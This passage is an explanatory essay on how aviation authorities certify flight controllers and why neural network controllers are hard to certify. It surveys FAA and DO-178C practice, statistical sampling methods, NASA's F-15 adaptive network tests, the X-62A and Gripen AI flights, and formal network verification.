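In April 2026, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposed a statistical way to certify neural networks. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then have to show by sampling, without examining the network's internals, that the network meets the limit. The paper's worked example is a car's emergency braking system, for which it adopts aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours.

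The sampling tool, RoMA, randomly alters an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, many times. For each altered version, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA fits a normal curve to them and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. A second tool averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

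RoMA estimates tiny probabilities from modest samples by fitting a normal curve and extrapolating from it. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean, and 1,000 samples seldom reach much beyond three. If one alteration in a million triggers a separate fault, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The scores can still pass the test for normality, and the fitted curve may give a failure probability of one in a billion when the true figure is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

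In a cited experiment on small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but if 1% means one percentage point, as in a similar comparison reported for language models, the error could still be 10 million times the target.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rely on the normal curve, but it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate an average to within one in a billion at 99% confidence. At a billion samples a second, that would take 73 years. The zero-failure rule would need only 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same confidence.

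The braking example includes no measurements, and Levy and Perl describe it as a proof of concept. They would have the authority state the acceptable risk and the covered conditions before testing, which is sensible whatever the sampling method. But their proposed tools have not been used to show that any network meets aviation's target. The tools also assess each output separately. In a flight control loop, a series of slightly wrong commands can build up an oscillation even though a single wrong command may do no harm.

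## How does aviation approve flight controllers today?

To grant an airworthiness approval, an aviation authority must find that the aircraft or its equipment is safe to fly. Engineers support that finding with safety analysis, disciplined software development, simulation, flight tests and redundant hardware. No authority asks for three billion hours of testing, or for proof that a controller is close to optimal. A controller that is far from optimal can still pass if it meets the minimum standards.

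In the US, section 25.1309 of the federal regulations is the general safety rule for equipment and systems on large airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes an acceptable way to comply with it in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

### One in a billion

Engineers first list the ways each function could fail, such as the elevator moving fully up without a command. They then classify each failure by its effect. This classification determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully they must develop the software involved.

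| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
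| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the strictest limit, the one for catastrophic failures, from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours across all of an aircraft's systems. It assumes a round number of 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. The FAA treats the limits as guidelines. It may accept a calculated rate up to three times the catastrophic limit, and it warns that even a rate within the limit may not be sufficient evidence.

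Engineers calculate these figures from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has two flight control computers and is lost only if both fail. Each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, so on a ten-hour flight each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Dividing by ten hours gives one in a billion per hour, which just meets the limit. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a fire, the rate rises to one in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the limit.

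With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. When it revised its rules, the FAA (2024) explained that it would not accept a calculation showing a single failure to be improbable enough to allow, because it would not trust the estimate. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight and brought down a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, engineers added redundancy so that a repeat would take three failures instead of two.

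### Levels, traces and coverage

Two computers running the same faulty program can fail together, and the failure rates of their parts don't account for that fault. Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but the FAA notes that a complex system may have too many states to test. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and finished product. Developers don't have to calculate a failure probability for the program itself.

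Two industry standards set out this work. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE, covers aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software. Engineers use ARP4754B to assign each function and component a level from A to E. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D. Redundancy can lower the required level. If two independently developed components must both go wrong to cause a catastrophe, developers may build both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C or higher.

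Much of the work is tracing requirements to code and tests. Suppose a high-level requirement is that the autopilot must never command more than 30 degrees of bank. The developers break this down into low-level requirements, such as "if the bank command exceeds 30, replace it with 30", which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A reviewer can follow the high-level requirement to a line of code and to a test with a bank command of 35, and can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements.

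Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four tests are enough:

| A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
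| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third differ only in B, and the last two differ only in C. Each of these differences changes the outcome. If no test reaches a piece of code, the developers have missed a test or a requirement, or have written a function that isn't required.

Military authorities approve their own aircraft in a similar way. The US armed forces use MIL-HDBK-516C as a list of airworthiness criteria and MIL-STD-882E for system safety. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rank hazards by severity and probability, and software by how much control it has over a hazard. An authorized official can then formally accept the remaining risk, so a military aircraft may fly with a known hazard that would ground an airliner.

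### Clearing a control law

A program can meet every DO-178C objective and still implement a bad control law, such as one that overcorrects at high speed. Engineers must therefore also clear the law, which means showing that it works satisfactorily throughout the flight envelope. They choose a grid of speeds, altitudes and loadings, approximate the aircraft with linear equations at each grid point, and calculate the stability margins there. The usual US military minimums are a gain margin of 6 decibels, which the X-43A project also required, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. They also check handling criteria, such as how fast the aircraft responds and how quickly its oscillations die away. The military specification MIL-F-8785C grades handling from Level 1, which is clearly adequate for the task, to Level 3, at which the pilot can still control the aircraft but may have to work too hard.

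Engineers then simulate the loop over time to include nonlinear effects that the linear equations only approximate (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, 2016). In Monte Carlo runs, a computer picks the weight, the wind and the errors in the model at random, within set tolerances. Testing every combination of extremes is rarely practical, because 20 uncertain quantities, each at its highest or lowest value, give 1,048,576 combinations at a single grid point. The worst case may also lie between the extremes.

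Engineers can also search for the worst case. *Flight Control Optimization from Design to Assessment* (Boughari, 2017) lists optimisation among five newer techniques that researchers have applied to a benchmark clearance problem. An evolutionary algorithm can run this search by evolving combinations of flight conditions and model errors instead of controllers, giving high scores to those that bring the aircraft close to losing control. As with the stress tests of ACAS X, failing to find a dangerous combination does not prove that none exists.

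Test pilots usually begin in the middle of the envelope and move outwards in small steps. After each step, engineers compare the measured and predicted responses and correct the model if necessary. The X-43A's booster had to accelerate through its whole speed range on its first launch, so its engineers could not correct the model between steps. If a control law fails a criterion in some part of the envelope, engineers can change the law or keep the aircraft out of that part.

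### The Citation X studies

Boughari put evolved controllers for the Cessna Citation X, a business jet, through part of this process. She took her models from a research flight simulator and did not fly the controllers on a real aircraft. She used an evolutionary search to choose the weights for the H-infinity method, which then calculated the controller. The search's score combined tracking error, overshoot and γ, the weighted amplification that should stay below 1.

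She compared a genetic algorithm with differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones. For example, if three candidates have the values 4, 10 and 6 for a parameter, and the scaling factor is 0.5, the new value is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 6. The algorithm then mixes the new values with those of an existing candidate, and the result replaces that candidate only if it scores at least as well.

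The grid combined 72 pairs of speed and altitude with 12 loadings, for 864 points. With differential evolution, the pitch controller missed the handling criteria at 4 points and the roll controller at 13. With the genetic algorithm, they missed them at 9 and 18 points, respectively. The failures lay at the limits of the envelope, where the aircraft overshot commands by more than 30% and took a long time to settle. Boughari describes the differential evolution result as clearing 99.5% of the envelope for pitch and 98.5% for roll. These percentages are shares of grid points, not probabilities of a good flight, and a developer seeking approval would still have to deal with the points that failed.

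The stability margins were good at most points. One loop that Boughari plots has a gain margin of 6.5 decibels and a phase margin of 60 degrees. But this phase margin applies at about 11 cycles a second, where 60 degrees equals a delay of only 15 milliseconds. Some computers update their commands only every 20 milliseconds, so the developers would have to be sure the model already includes every such delay.

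For roll, the average γ rose to 1.09 at the heaviest loadings, so the H-infinity guarantee against model error did not hold there. Even a γ below 1 means less than usual here, because the search chose the weights that define γ. Boughari also ran 160 simulations with random errors of up to 5% in the mass and the centre of gravity, and the aircraft remained stable in all of them. By the 3/n rule, the probability of instability under such errors is below about 2%. The runs did not vary the aerodynamic data, one of the things the X-43A's engineers had got wrong.

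### Between the grid points

Boughari, Ghazi and colleagues cleared a simpler controller for the same aircraft in *New Methodology for Optimal Flight Control using Differential Evolution Algorithms* (2017). They used differential evolution to choose the weights for an LQR controller and the gains of an extra loop that tracks commands. At all the grid points, the linear models overshot by less than 30% and settled within 2 seconds. The controllers also followed commands in simulations of the full nonlinear model at more than 500 points.

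At least half of the 72 speed and altitude combinations, however, did not come directly from the simulator. It supplied linear models for only 36, at altitudes 5,000 feet apart. The researchers divided the envelope into 26 regions and fitted a formula in each:

A(h, v) = A₀ + A₁h + A₂v + A₃hv

Here h is the altitude, v is the airspeed and A is the matrix that describes the aircraft. They used the formula to estimate models at the corners of the regions, including some corners that lay beyond the simulator's points. They then calculated one controller for the centre of each region and used it at all four corners.

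Boughari and colleagues report that the formula's largest error was less than a ten-billionth of one percent, but they measured this error at the same simulator points they used to fit the formula. Each region contains only three or four of these points, and a formula with four adjustable coefficients can normally pass exactly through four points, however badly it describes the aircraft between them. Comparing the formula with simulator points left out of the fit would test its accuracy.

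Even with a perfect model at each grid point, a loop can be stable at two neighbouring points and unstable between them. Suppose the loop at one point is

dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y

and at the next it is

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = 10x − y

In both loops every deviation eventually dies away. If the coefficients change steadily from one point to the next, the loop halfway between them is

dx/dt = −x + 5y, dy/dt = 5x − y

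When x and y are equal, this gives dx/dt = 4x, so the deviation grows.

An aircraft's equations normally change much less than this between neighbouring points, so it is reasonable to expect good margins between two points that both have them. Clearance relies on that expectation without proving it. A limit on how fast the margin can change would guarantee a minimum margin between the points. For example, if the margin can't fall by more than 1 decibel per 1,000 feet, and two points at the same speed but 5,000 feet apart both have 6 decibels, the margin between them at that speed stays at or above 3.5 decibels. Lyapunov functions can also cover a continuous range of speeds and altitudes. Boughari used them this way, but only for the aircraft without a controller.

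### What breaks for a neural network

Evolved gains like these fit the existing system fairly well. They go into an ordinary control law, programmers can write the code from requirements, and the clearance checks are the same whether an engineer or an algorithm chose the gains. But Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the FAA, consider evolving the program itself extremely unlikely to find a use in civil aircraft, because a random process "can never guarantee results".

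With a neural network, developers can still write high-level requirements, such as a maximum path error, but not low-level ones. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that the intended behaviour comes from training and isn't written down. Marquis and Farhood's reward, for example, encourages accurate flying but doesn't specify which command the controller should give in a given situation.

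Without low-level requirements, a reviewer has nothing to trace the weights to. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find a document that explains why the bank command is limited to 30 degrees, but nobody can explain why one of the thousands of parameters in a trained network is 0.213 and not 0.214. The reviewer can easily check that the aircraft's computer holds the same weights as the trained network, but can't easily check whether those weights are good. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that engineers often can't trace a network to its requirements by inspection, and must do so by demonstrating its behaviour.

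Structural coverage also becomes almost meaningless. The code for a ReLU network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, so a single test runs every statement. In that test, the decision "is the sum negative?" is normally true for some units and false for others. Since this decision has only one condition, the test satisfies even the Level A criterion for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that one test can achieve 100% coverage. But that test exercises only one of the network's linear regions, of which there may be millions.

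A single test can also cover the code of an LQR controller, which only multiplies the state by a matrix of gains. But the whole controller is one linear rule, so engineers can calculate its margins, and they can trace the gains to the Riccati equation and the weights the designer chose.

Some networks are easier to approve. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge in which Goodrich and Barron Associates replaced a very large lookup table with a small network. The developers froze the network after training, compared its output with a detailed model of the fuel system, and proved limits on how nonlinear it could be. Wilkinson and colleagues thought that using it in flight would raise much the same concerns as using a conventional gauge. However, the fuel-system model gives the correct output for every input. Developers of a flight controller usually have no such reference for the correct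 commands, and each command also changes the controller's next input.

### A runway-sign network

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel examined how far existing standards can accommodate a neural network. Their hypothetical system finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure is minor and Level D is enough. A version that brakes automatically at a "do not enter" sign would need Level C, and one that guides an aircraft without a pilot would need Level B or A.

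At Level D, developers avoid the worst problems because they don't have to verify low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had them reviewed for accuracy and consistency. They also grouped the test images so that a reviewer could see which requirement each one tested. They concluded that such a network can meet all the Level D objectives, although they tested theirs on an ordinary PC and did not apply for approval.

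The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs. It detected more than 99% in a test set of flight simulator images and about 50 real ones, mostly frames from online videos of taxiing aircraft. But even if it had made no errors on 50 real signs, its true error rate on such signs could still be as high as 5.8%, above the 5% the requirement allows. Dmitriev and colleagues had also retrained the network several times after studying its failures on the simulated images, so those images were no longer a fresh test.

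For Level C and above, proposed substitutes for the missing evidence include measuring which units the tests activate and watching for unusual activations in flight. These ideas were still being evaluated.

The FAA has since agreed to a way of approving a real Level D network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace uses a small network to recommend cruising altitudes, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company submitted the network's design, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA accepted that evidence of this kind could show compliance. The pilot decides whether to follow the network's recommendations.

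### How ACAS X won acceptance

ACAS X has a more serious task, since its advice is meant to prevent collisions. An optimisation program computed the table of advice, and nobody wrote a requirement for each entry. Even so, RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018, and the FAA approves equipment built to it. The evidence came from simulated encounters, scripted flight tests and a trial in ordinary operations.

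It helped that the table, unlike a network's weights, can be checked one entry at a time. Each entry gives the expected cost of one piece of advice in one situation and must satisfy Bellman's equation, so anyone with the model and the costs can repeat the calculation. If the advice looks wrong in simulation, the developers can change the costs and compute a new table. Checking the entries can show that the table is optimal for the model, but not that the model resembles real encounters. The software also interpolates between entries, so checking them doesn't fully verify its behavior between grid points.

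The developers could also compare it with its predecessor, TCAS, which airliners had carried for more than twenty years. They had radar recordings of how aircraft move when they come close to each other, so they could simulate realistic encounters with both systems and count the near collisions. This was much easier than showing directly that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours.

ACAS X is also a last resort. Suppose that without it, two aircraft would come dangerously close once in 10 million hours, and that it fails to separate them in 10% of those cases. The rate would then fall to once in 100 million hours. A few thousand simulated encounters are enough to estimate the 10%. The developers must also simulate encounters that would have ended safely without ACAS X, because bad advice could turn one of these into a collision.

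The published standard includes the algorithms and the tables, so the authorities could examine one set of logic for all manufacturers. Each manufacturer has to show only that its equipment reproduces that logic correctly.

A learned controller that moves the elevator would have few of these advantages. It acts throughout the flight, so it can cause an accident on its own. On a new type of aircraft, developers would also have no earlier controller to compare it with and no decades of recorded flights to build tests from.

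## How were learned controllers cleared for the flights they have made?

Neural networks have helped to control crewed jets since 1999. They flew under experimental clearance, which a test organisation or authority gives to a particular aircraft for a planned set of flights. The crews must be trained for the tests and stay within strict limits. Type approval is broader, covering every aircraft built to a design, flown by any qualified crew anywhere in the flight envelope. Engineers seeking experimental clearance mainly have to show that the crew can return safely if the controller fails, while type approval also requires them to show that it very rarely fails.

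A company that says AI flew an aircraft may mean that a learned agent chose manoeuvres, such as a steep left turn, while a conventional controller moved the control surfaces and enforced the aircraft's limits. It may instead mean that the learned part helped to move the surfaces, which puts it in the loop that keeps the aircraft stable. A little too much gain or delay in that loop can start an oscillation.

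### A network trained for the wrong nozzles

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, was designed to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Engineers trained its earliest neural network on the ground to reproduce aerodynamic data, such as how strongly the tail pitches the nose at a given speed and angle of attack. In flight, an LQR controller used these numbers to solve the Riccati equation for its gains, and the network itself issued no commands.

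*Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes how the team first ran the network in flight while instruments only recorded its output. The engineers then connected it to the controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional system. FlightGlobal counted 15 flights over four weeks in 1999, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. NASA said the system worked extremely well but overshot a bit in pitch, and some pilots called it "a bit sloppy".

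The network had learned the wrong aerodynamics. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that its training data described the aircraft with square engine nozzles, but the aircraft now had round ones. The tests had shown a symptom of this mistake, but the team identified the mistake only after the 1999 flights had ended. Davidson and colleagues count good handling among the achievements of those flights.

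When the project resumed in 2001, the team kept the faulty network to see whether an algorithm that learned in flight could find the error. They flew the algorithm in 2003 but didn't let it influence the controls. Its estimate of how the pitching moment changes with angle of attack differed from the faulty network's value by more than 50%. In simulation, its corrections improved the predicted pitch handling from Level 2 to Level 1.

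### Planning for the worst command

In 2006 the team flew a different kind of network, which adapted in flight and added corrections to the control-surface commands. The controller compared the aircraft's response with an ideal response calculated on board. If the two differed enough, the network changed its weights, up to 80 times a second, until the error shrank.

A Lyapunov proof showed that the errors and the weights would stay within bounds, but the engineers didn't rely on it for safety. The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate, while the aircraft's main flight control system had four channels. The engineers therefore assumed that the network might at any moment drive a control surface rapidly to one side and hold it there, a failure called a hardover. The pilots required that switching the network off never change the load on the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or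 0.5 g sideways.

Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that one safeguard failed in simulation. It switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as an angle of attack of 12 degrees or a set load. In a simulated hardover, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching up so fast that the load peaked at about 10.5 g.

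The engineers kept this safeguard but added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. The limiter sets a window around the command. The command can change at any speed within this window, and the window slowly follows it. A network correcting for a jammed surface can therefore build up a large command gradually, but a hardover soon reaches the edge of the window. The limiter then restricts the command to the window's slow rate of movement and stops the network from learning. If the command stays against the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. With the limiter, the load in the same simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

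For each manoeuvre that would put heavy loads on the structure, the engineers also simulated a hardover at every half second, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If a run predicted more than 80% of the load the structure was designed for, they didn't fly that test unless further analysis cleared it.

The team tested the software against written requirements, and a witness confirmed each pass or failure. Some tests failed, and the team accepted minor faults and used procedures to work around them. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the cockpit switches allowed about 450 configurations and that the team tested only a small subset. To keep the pilot from using an untested configuration, the control room approved each switch selection in advance and checked it afterwards. Turning on the network and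 a simulated failure could take 14 switch actions.

The cleared envelope ran from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and up to Mach 0.95, but the pilots rated the adapting network only at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They flew first without the network, then with it on a healthy aircraft, then with simulated failures that grew step by step.

### Better margins, until the next manoeuvre

One of the simulated failures made the F-15 less stable. Its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, moved with the angle of attack. The engineers destabilised the aircraft by changing how far the canards moved and eventually reversing their direction. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth calculated the stability margins from flight measurements. Here the gain margin is how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

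| Canard setting (normal = 1) | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |

At the most severe setting in the table, the network raised the fall in gain needed to make the aircraft unstable from 18% to 44%. A 44% fall corresponds to a gain margin of 5.0 decibels, which is still below the usual military minimum of 6.

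However, a margin describes a fixed controller, and this one's weights kept changing. To calculate the margins, Bosworth froze the weights at their average over one test manoeuvre, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at the −1.5 setting, the weights changed again and raised the loop's gain further. The aircraft followed the ideal response more closely, but its margin against too much gain shrank. The network did not measure its own margins, so it would have reacted to a shrinking margin only once the aircraft had begun to oscillate.

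### Pilots and network adapting together

The other simulated failure jammed the left stabilator, one of the two moving halves of the tail. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. The pilots flew in formation with another jet and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from the network. Pitch response generally improved, but one pilot had a pilot-induced roll oscillation in two of his three tests, meaning that his corrections were out of step with the aircraft and made the rolling worse. He rated precise roll control at 7, in the Level 3 range, in both tests.

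The engineers traced the oscillation to one weight, which fed rolling motion into the pitch commands. A larger value for another weight would have stopped the oscillation, but the network never learned that value. The designers had set the network to ignore errors up to 120% of those seen in moderately aggressive flying without failures, so that it would not adapt to a healthy aircraft. The roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation.

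The pilots also improved with practice. One of them, when he had little experience of the jammed tail, rated it 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise flying. On a later flight with the same failure, still without the network, he gave it a better rating of 3 for both. If the team had flown without the network first and with it later, they could easily have credited the network with the pilot's own improvement.

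*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, identified a deeper fault. One of the network's inputs was the controller's own error correction, which closely resembled the signal the network learned from, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Delays of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the computers meant some error always remained, so the weight kept growing and raised the gain until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation then produced more error for the network to learn from. The Lyapunov proof didn't rule this out, because an oscillation can stay within a bound and still be unpleasant to fly.

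The engineers removed that input, lowered the thresholds and made the network learn more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres. With the tail jammed, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the original one and 3 with the new one. In banking manoeuvres, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees a second to 7. Burken and colleagues say they would need more ratings for a definitive result.

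Bomben and colleagues add that even the original network had needed a lot of tuning, often with pilots in the simulator. They say this contradicts the promise of a controller that copes with unforeseen failures. The redesign relied on flights with the same jammed tail, so its better ratings are weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of damage.

### The X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded learned agents into it for an air combat programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) presents the flights as a demonstration that AI agents can control a full-scale fighter. The school's commandant, quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), said the agents controlled the aircraft's "flight path". An agent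 can do that by requesting turns and climbs from a conventional controller, so the quote doesn't establish that a neural network moved the control surfaces directly.

By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting. Safety pilots on board could take over from the agent, but they would have had hardly any time to notice and correct a mistake, so the gradual build-up and the automatic limits mattered at least as much as the pilots did.

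The aircraft has a safety trip system that can disengage an agent. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this system allowed the team to fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Such quick changes would have been much harder to justify if clearance had rested on evidence about each agent.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. If the software had stayed the same and all 21 flights had been independent and free of failures, the flights would have supported an upper limit of about 13% on the probability of failure per flight. Because the software changed so much, they don't support even that limit for the final version.

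ExecutiveGov (2024) calls the programme the first use of "machine learning-based autonomy" on flight-critical platforms. That holds only if "autonomy" excludes NASA's network, which adjusted an F-15's control surfaces in 2006 while a pilot flew. ExecutiveGov also quotes Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, as saying that dogfighting was the problem they had to solve to start testing autonomous AI in the air. In later work on the X-62A, students at the school helped to define the threats and evaluate an agent that evades missiles, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*.

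The Air Force Research Laboratory also flew learned agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours in July 2023. No crew was at risk, but a runaway aircraft could still have endangered people on the ground.

### The Gripen E

In June 2025, the defence company Helsing announced that its agent, Centaur, had flown on a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. Centaur learned air combat beyond visual range through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself. According to Helsing (2025), it carried out complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Saab (2025) reported three flights, the first on 28 May, and said the aircraft "gave control" to the agent.

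Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* gives a different account, in which the companies conducted the first two flights "via a simulator" and a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. If the pilot had to carry out each command, Centaur was only advising, and the pilot could ignore its mistakes. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* supports Saab's account that Centaur was in control, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

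Army Recognition reports that the tests used a standard Gripen E in civilian airspace, not a special test aircraft on a military range. This suggests that the fighter's ordinary flight controller still moved the control surfaces, whichever account of the pilot's role is right. Saab's team varied the starting distance, speed and angle of the encounters, and cut off Centaur's data from command and control. These changes were useful tests of Centaur's tactics, but not of whether a neural network could keep the aircraft stable.

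### Reinforcement learning on a business jet

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center, tested a controller that acted much more directly on the control surfaces. Its task was to make the aircraft rotate at the commanded rate. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* describes the flights, made on a Cessna Citation II, the type that Gavra and van Kampen had simulated. CS-25 is the European approval standard for large aeroplanes.

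The controller learned during the flight. It estimated how small control movements changed the aircraft's motion, fitted a linear model to the current conditions, and used reinforcement learning to minimise a quadratic cost. It is much more like an LQR controller that keeps updating its model than like Marquis and Farhood's network, which has 7,044 fixed parameters. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* describes the tests as, to the researchers' knowledge, the world's first of their kind on this class of aircraft. Their success is encouraging for adaptive control, but it isn't evidence that a large network trained in a simulator would be safe on the same jet.

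### Drones and evolved controllers

Two teams have raced learned controllers on small drones without having to show that a crash was unlikely, because a crash would destroy only a drone. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich published the results of races between human champions and Swift, a drone trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Swift won 15 of 25 races and lost several of the others by crashing. Its network output a total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional controller turned into motor commands. In April 2025 a drone from Delft beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a network that sent commands directly to the motors.

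In 2016, Kirk Scheper, Guido de Croon and colleagues at Delft published flight tests of an evolved controller on the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram drone with flapping wings that had to find a window and fly through it. The controller was a behaviour tree, a branching set of readable rules that decided when to turn. It succeeded in 88% of simulated flights. On the real drone, it succeeded in 54%, and only after the researchers had adjusted the rules by hand. A controller they had designed themselves succeeded in 46%.

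The rules were short enough for the researchers to understand and adjust, which Khantsis and Bourmistrova could not do with their evolved formulas. But the success rate fell from 88% in simulation to 54% in reality, which shows how much a simulated score can overstate real performance. That rate would be unacceptable on any crewed aircraft, however good the backup.

### From test flights to passengers

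None of these programmes led to routine use in airliners. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* reports that commercial aviation has not let machine learning make flight-critical decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a Delft study of the Citation's handling, calls practical use of such controllers in civil aviation "non-existent". Military aircraft have made more of the flights with learned controllers, but *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that work on military approval rules for machine learning lagged behind the civil work.

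Of these programmes, the F-15 programme has the most detailed published evidence, but an airliner developer would need to show more. Two test pilots rated the network while staff in a control room monitored its weights. The pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, which left them height to recover, and engineers approved each switch selection. An airliner has to fly below that height to take off and land, and its crew would have to manage without those engineers.

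The F-15's backup had an advantage that it would lose in service, because the damage was simulated. When the limiter disconnected the network, the simulated failure ended too, and the pilot had a fully working aircraft again. After real damage, the conventional controller would take over an aircraft whose tail was still jammed. The network would be most useful when the conventional controller could no longer handle the damage, and switching back might not save the aircraft then.

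## Can software prove that a neural network never gives a dangerous command?

The F-15's engineers planned every flight around the risk of a hardover command. If a network's weights stay fixed after training, a program called a network verifier can sometimes rule out such a command. The engineer supplies the network, a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The region might be every combination of airspeed between 80 and 100 metres per second and angle of attack below 10 degrees, and the allowed outputs elevator commands of at most 5 degrees. The verifier either proves that every input in the region gives an allowed output, finds an input that doesn't (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

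Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. But it covers only what the network does in a single pass, from one set of sensor readings to one command.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with one input, x, and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds together:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. Interval bounding, the simplest method, goes through the network unit by unit and keeps only the lowest and highest values each could have. Each unit here has an input between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds the sum between 0 and 2, so it can't rule out a command of 1.6.

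In fact y never exceeds 1. ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1, and ReLU(−x) only at x = −1, so they can't both be 1. Interval bounding misses this because it treats the two units' inputs as independent, though they are the same.

Splitting the region into two cases solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and y is again between 0 and 1. These cases cover the whole region, so the property holds.

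A verifier can also keep straight lines instead of numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

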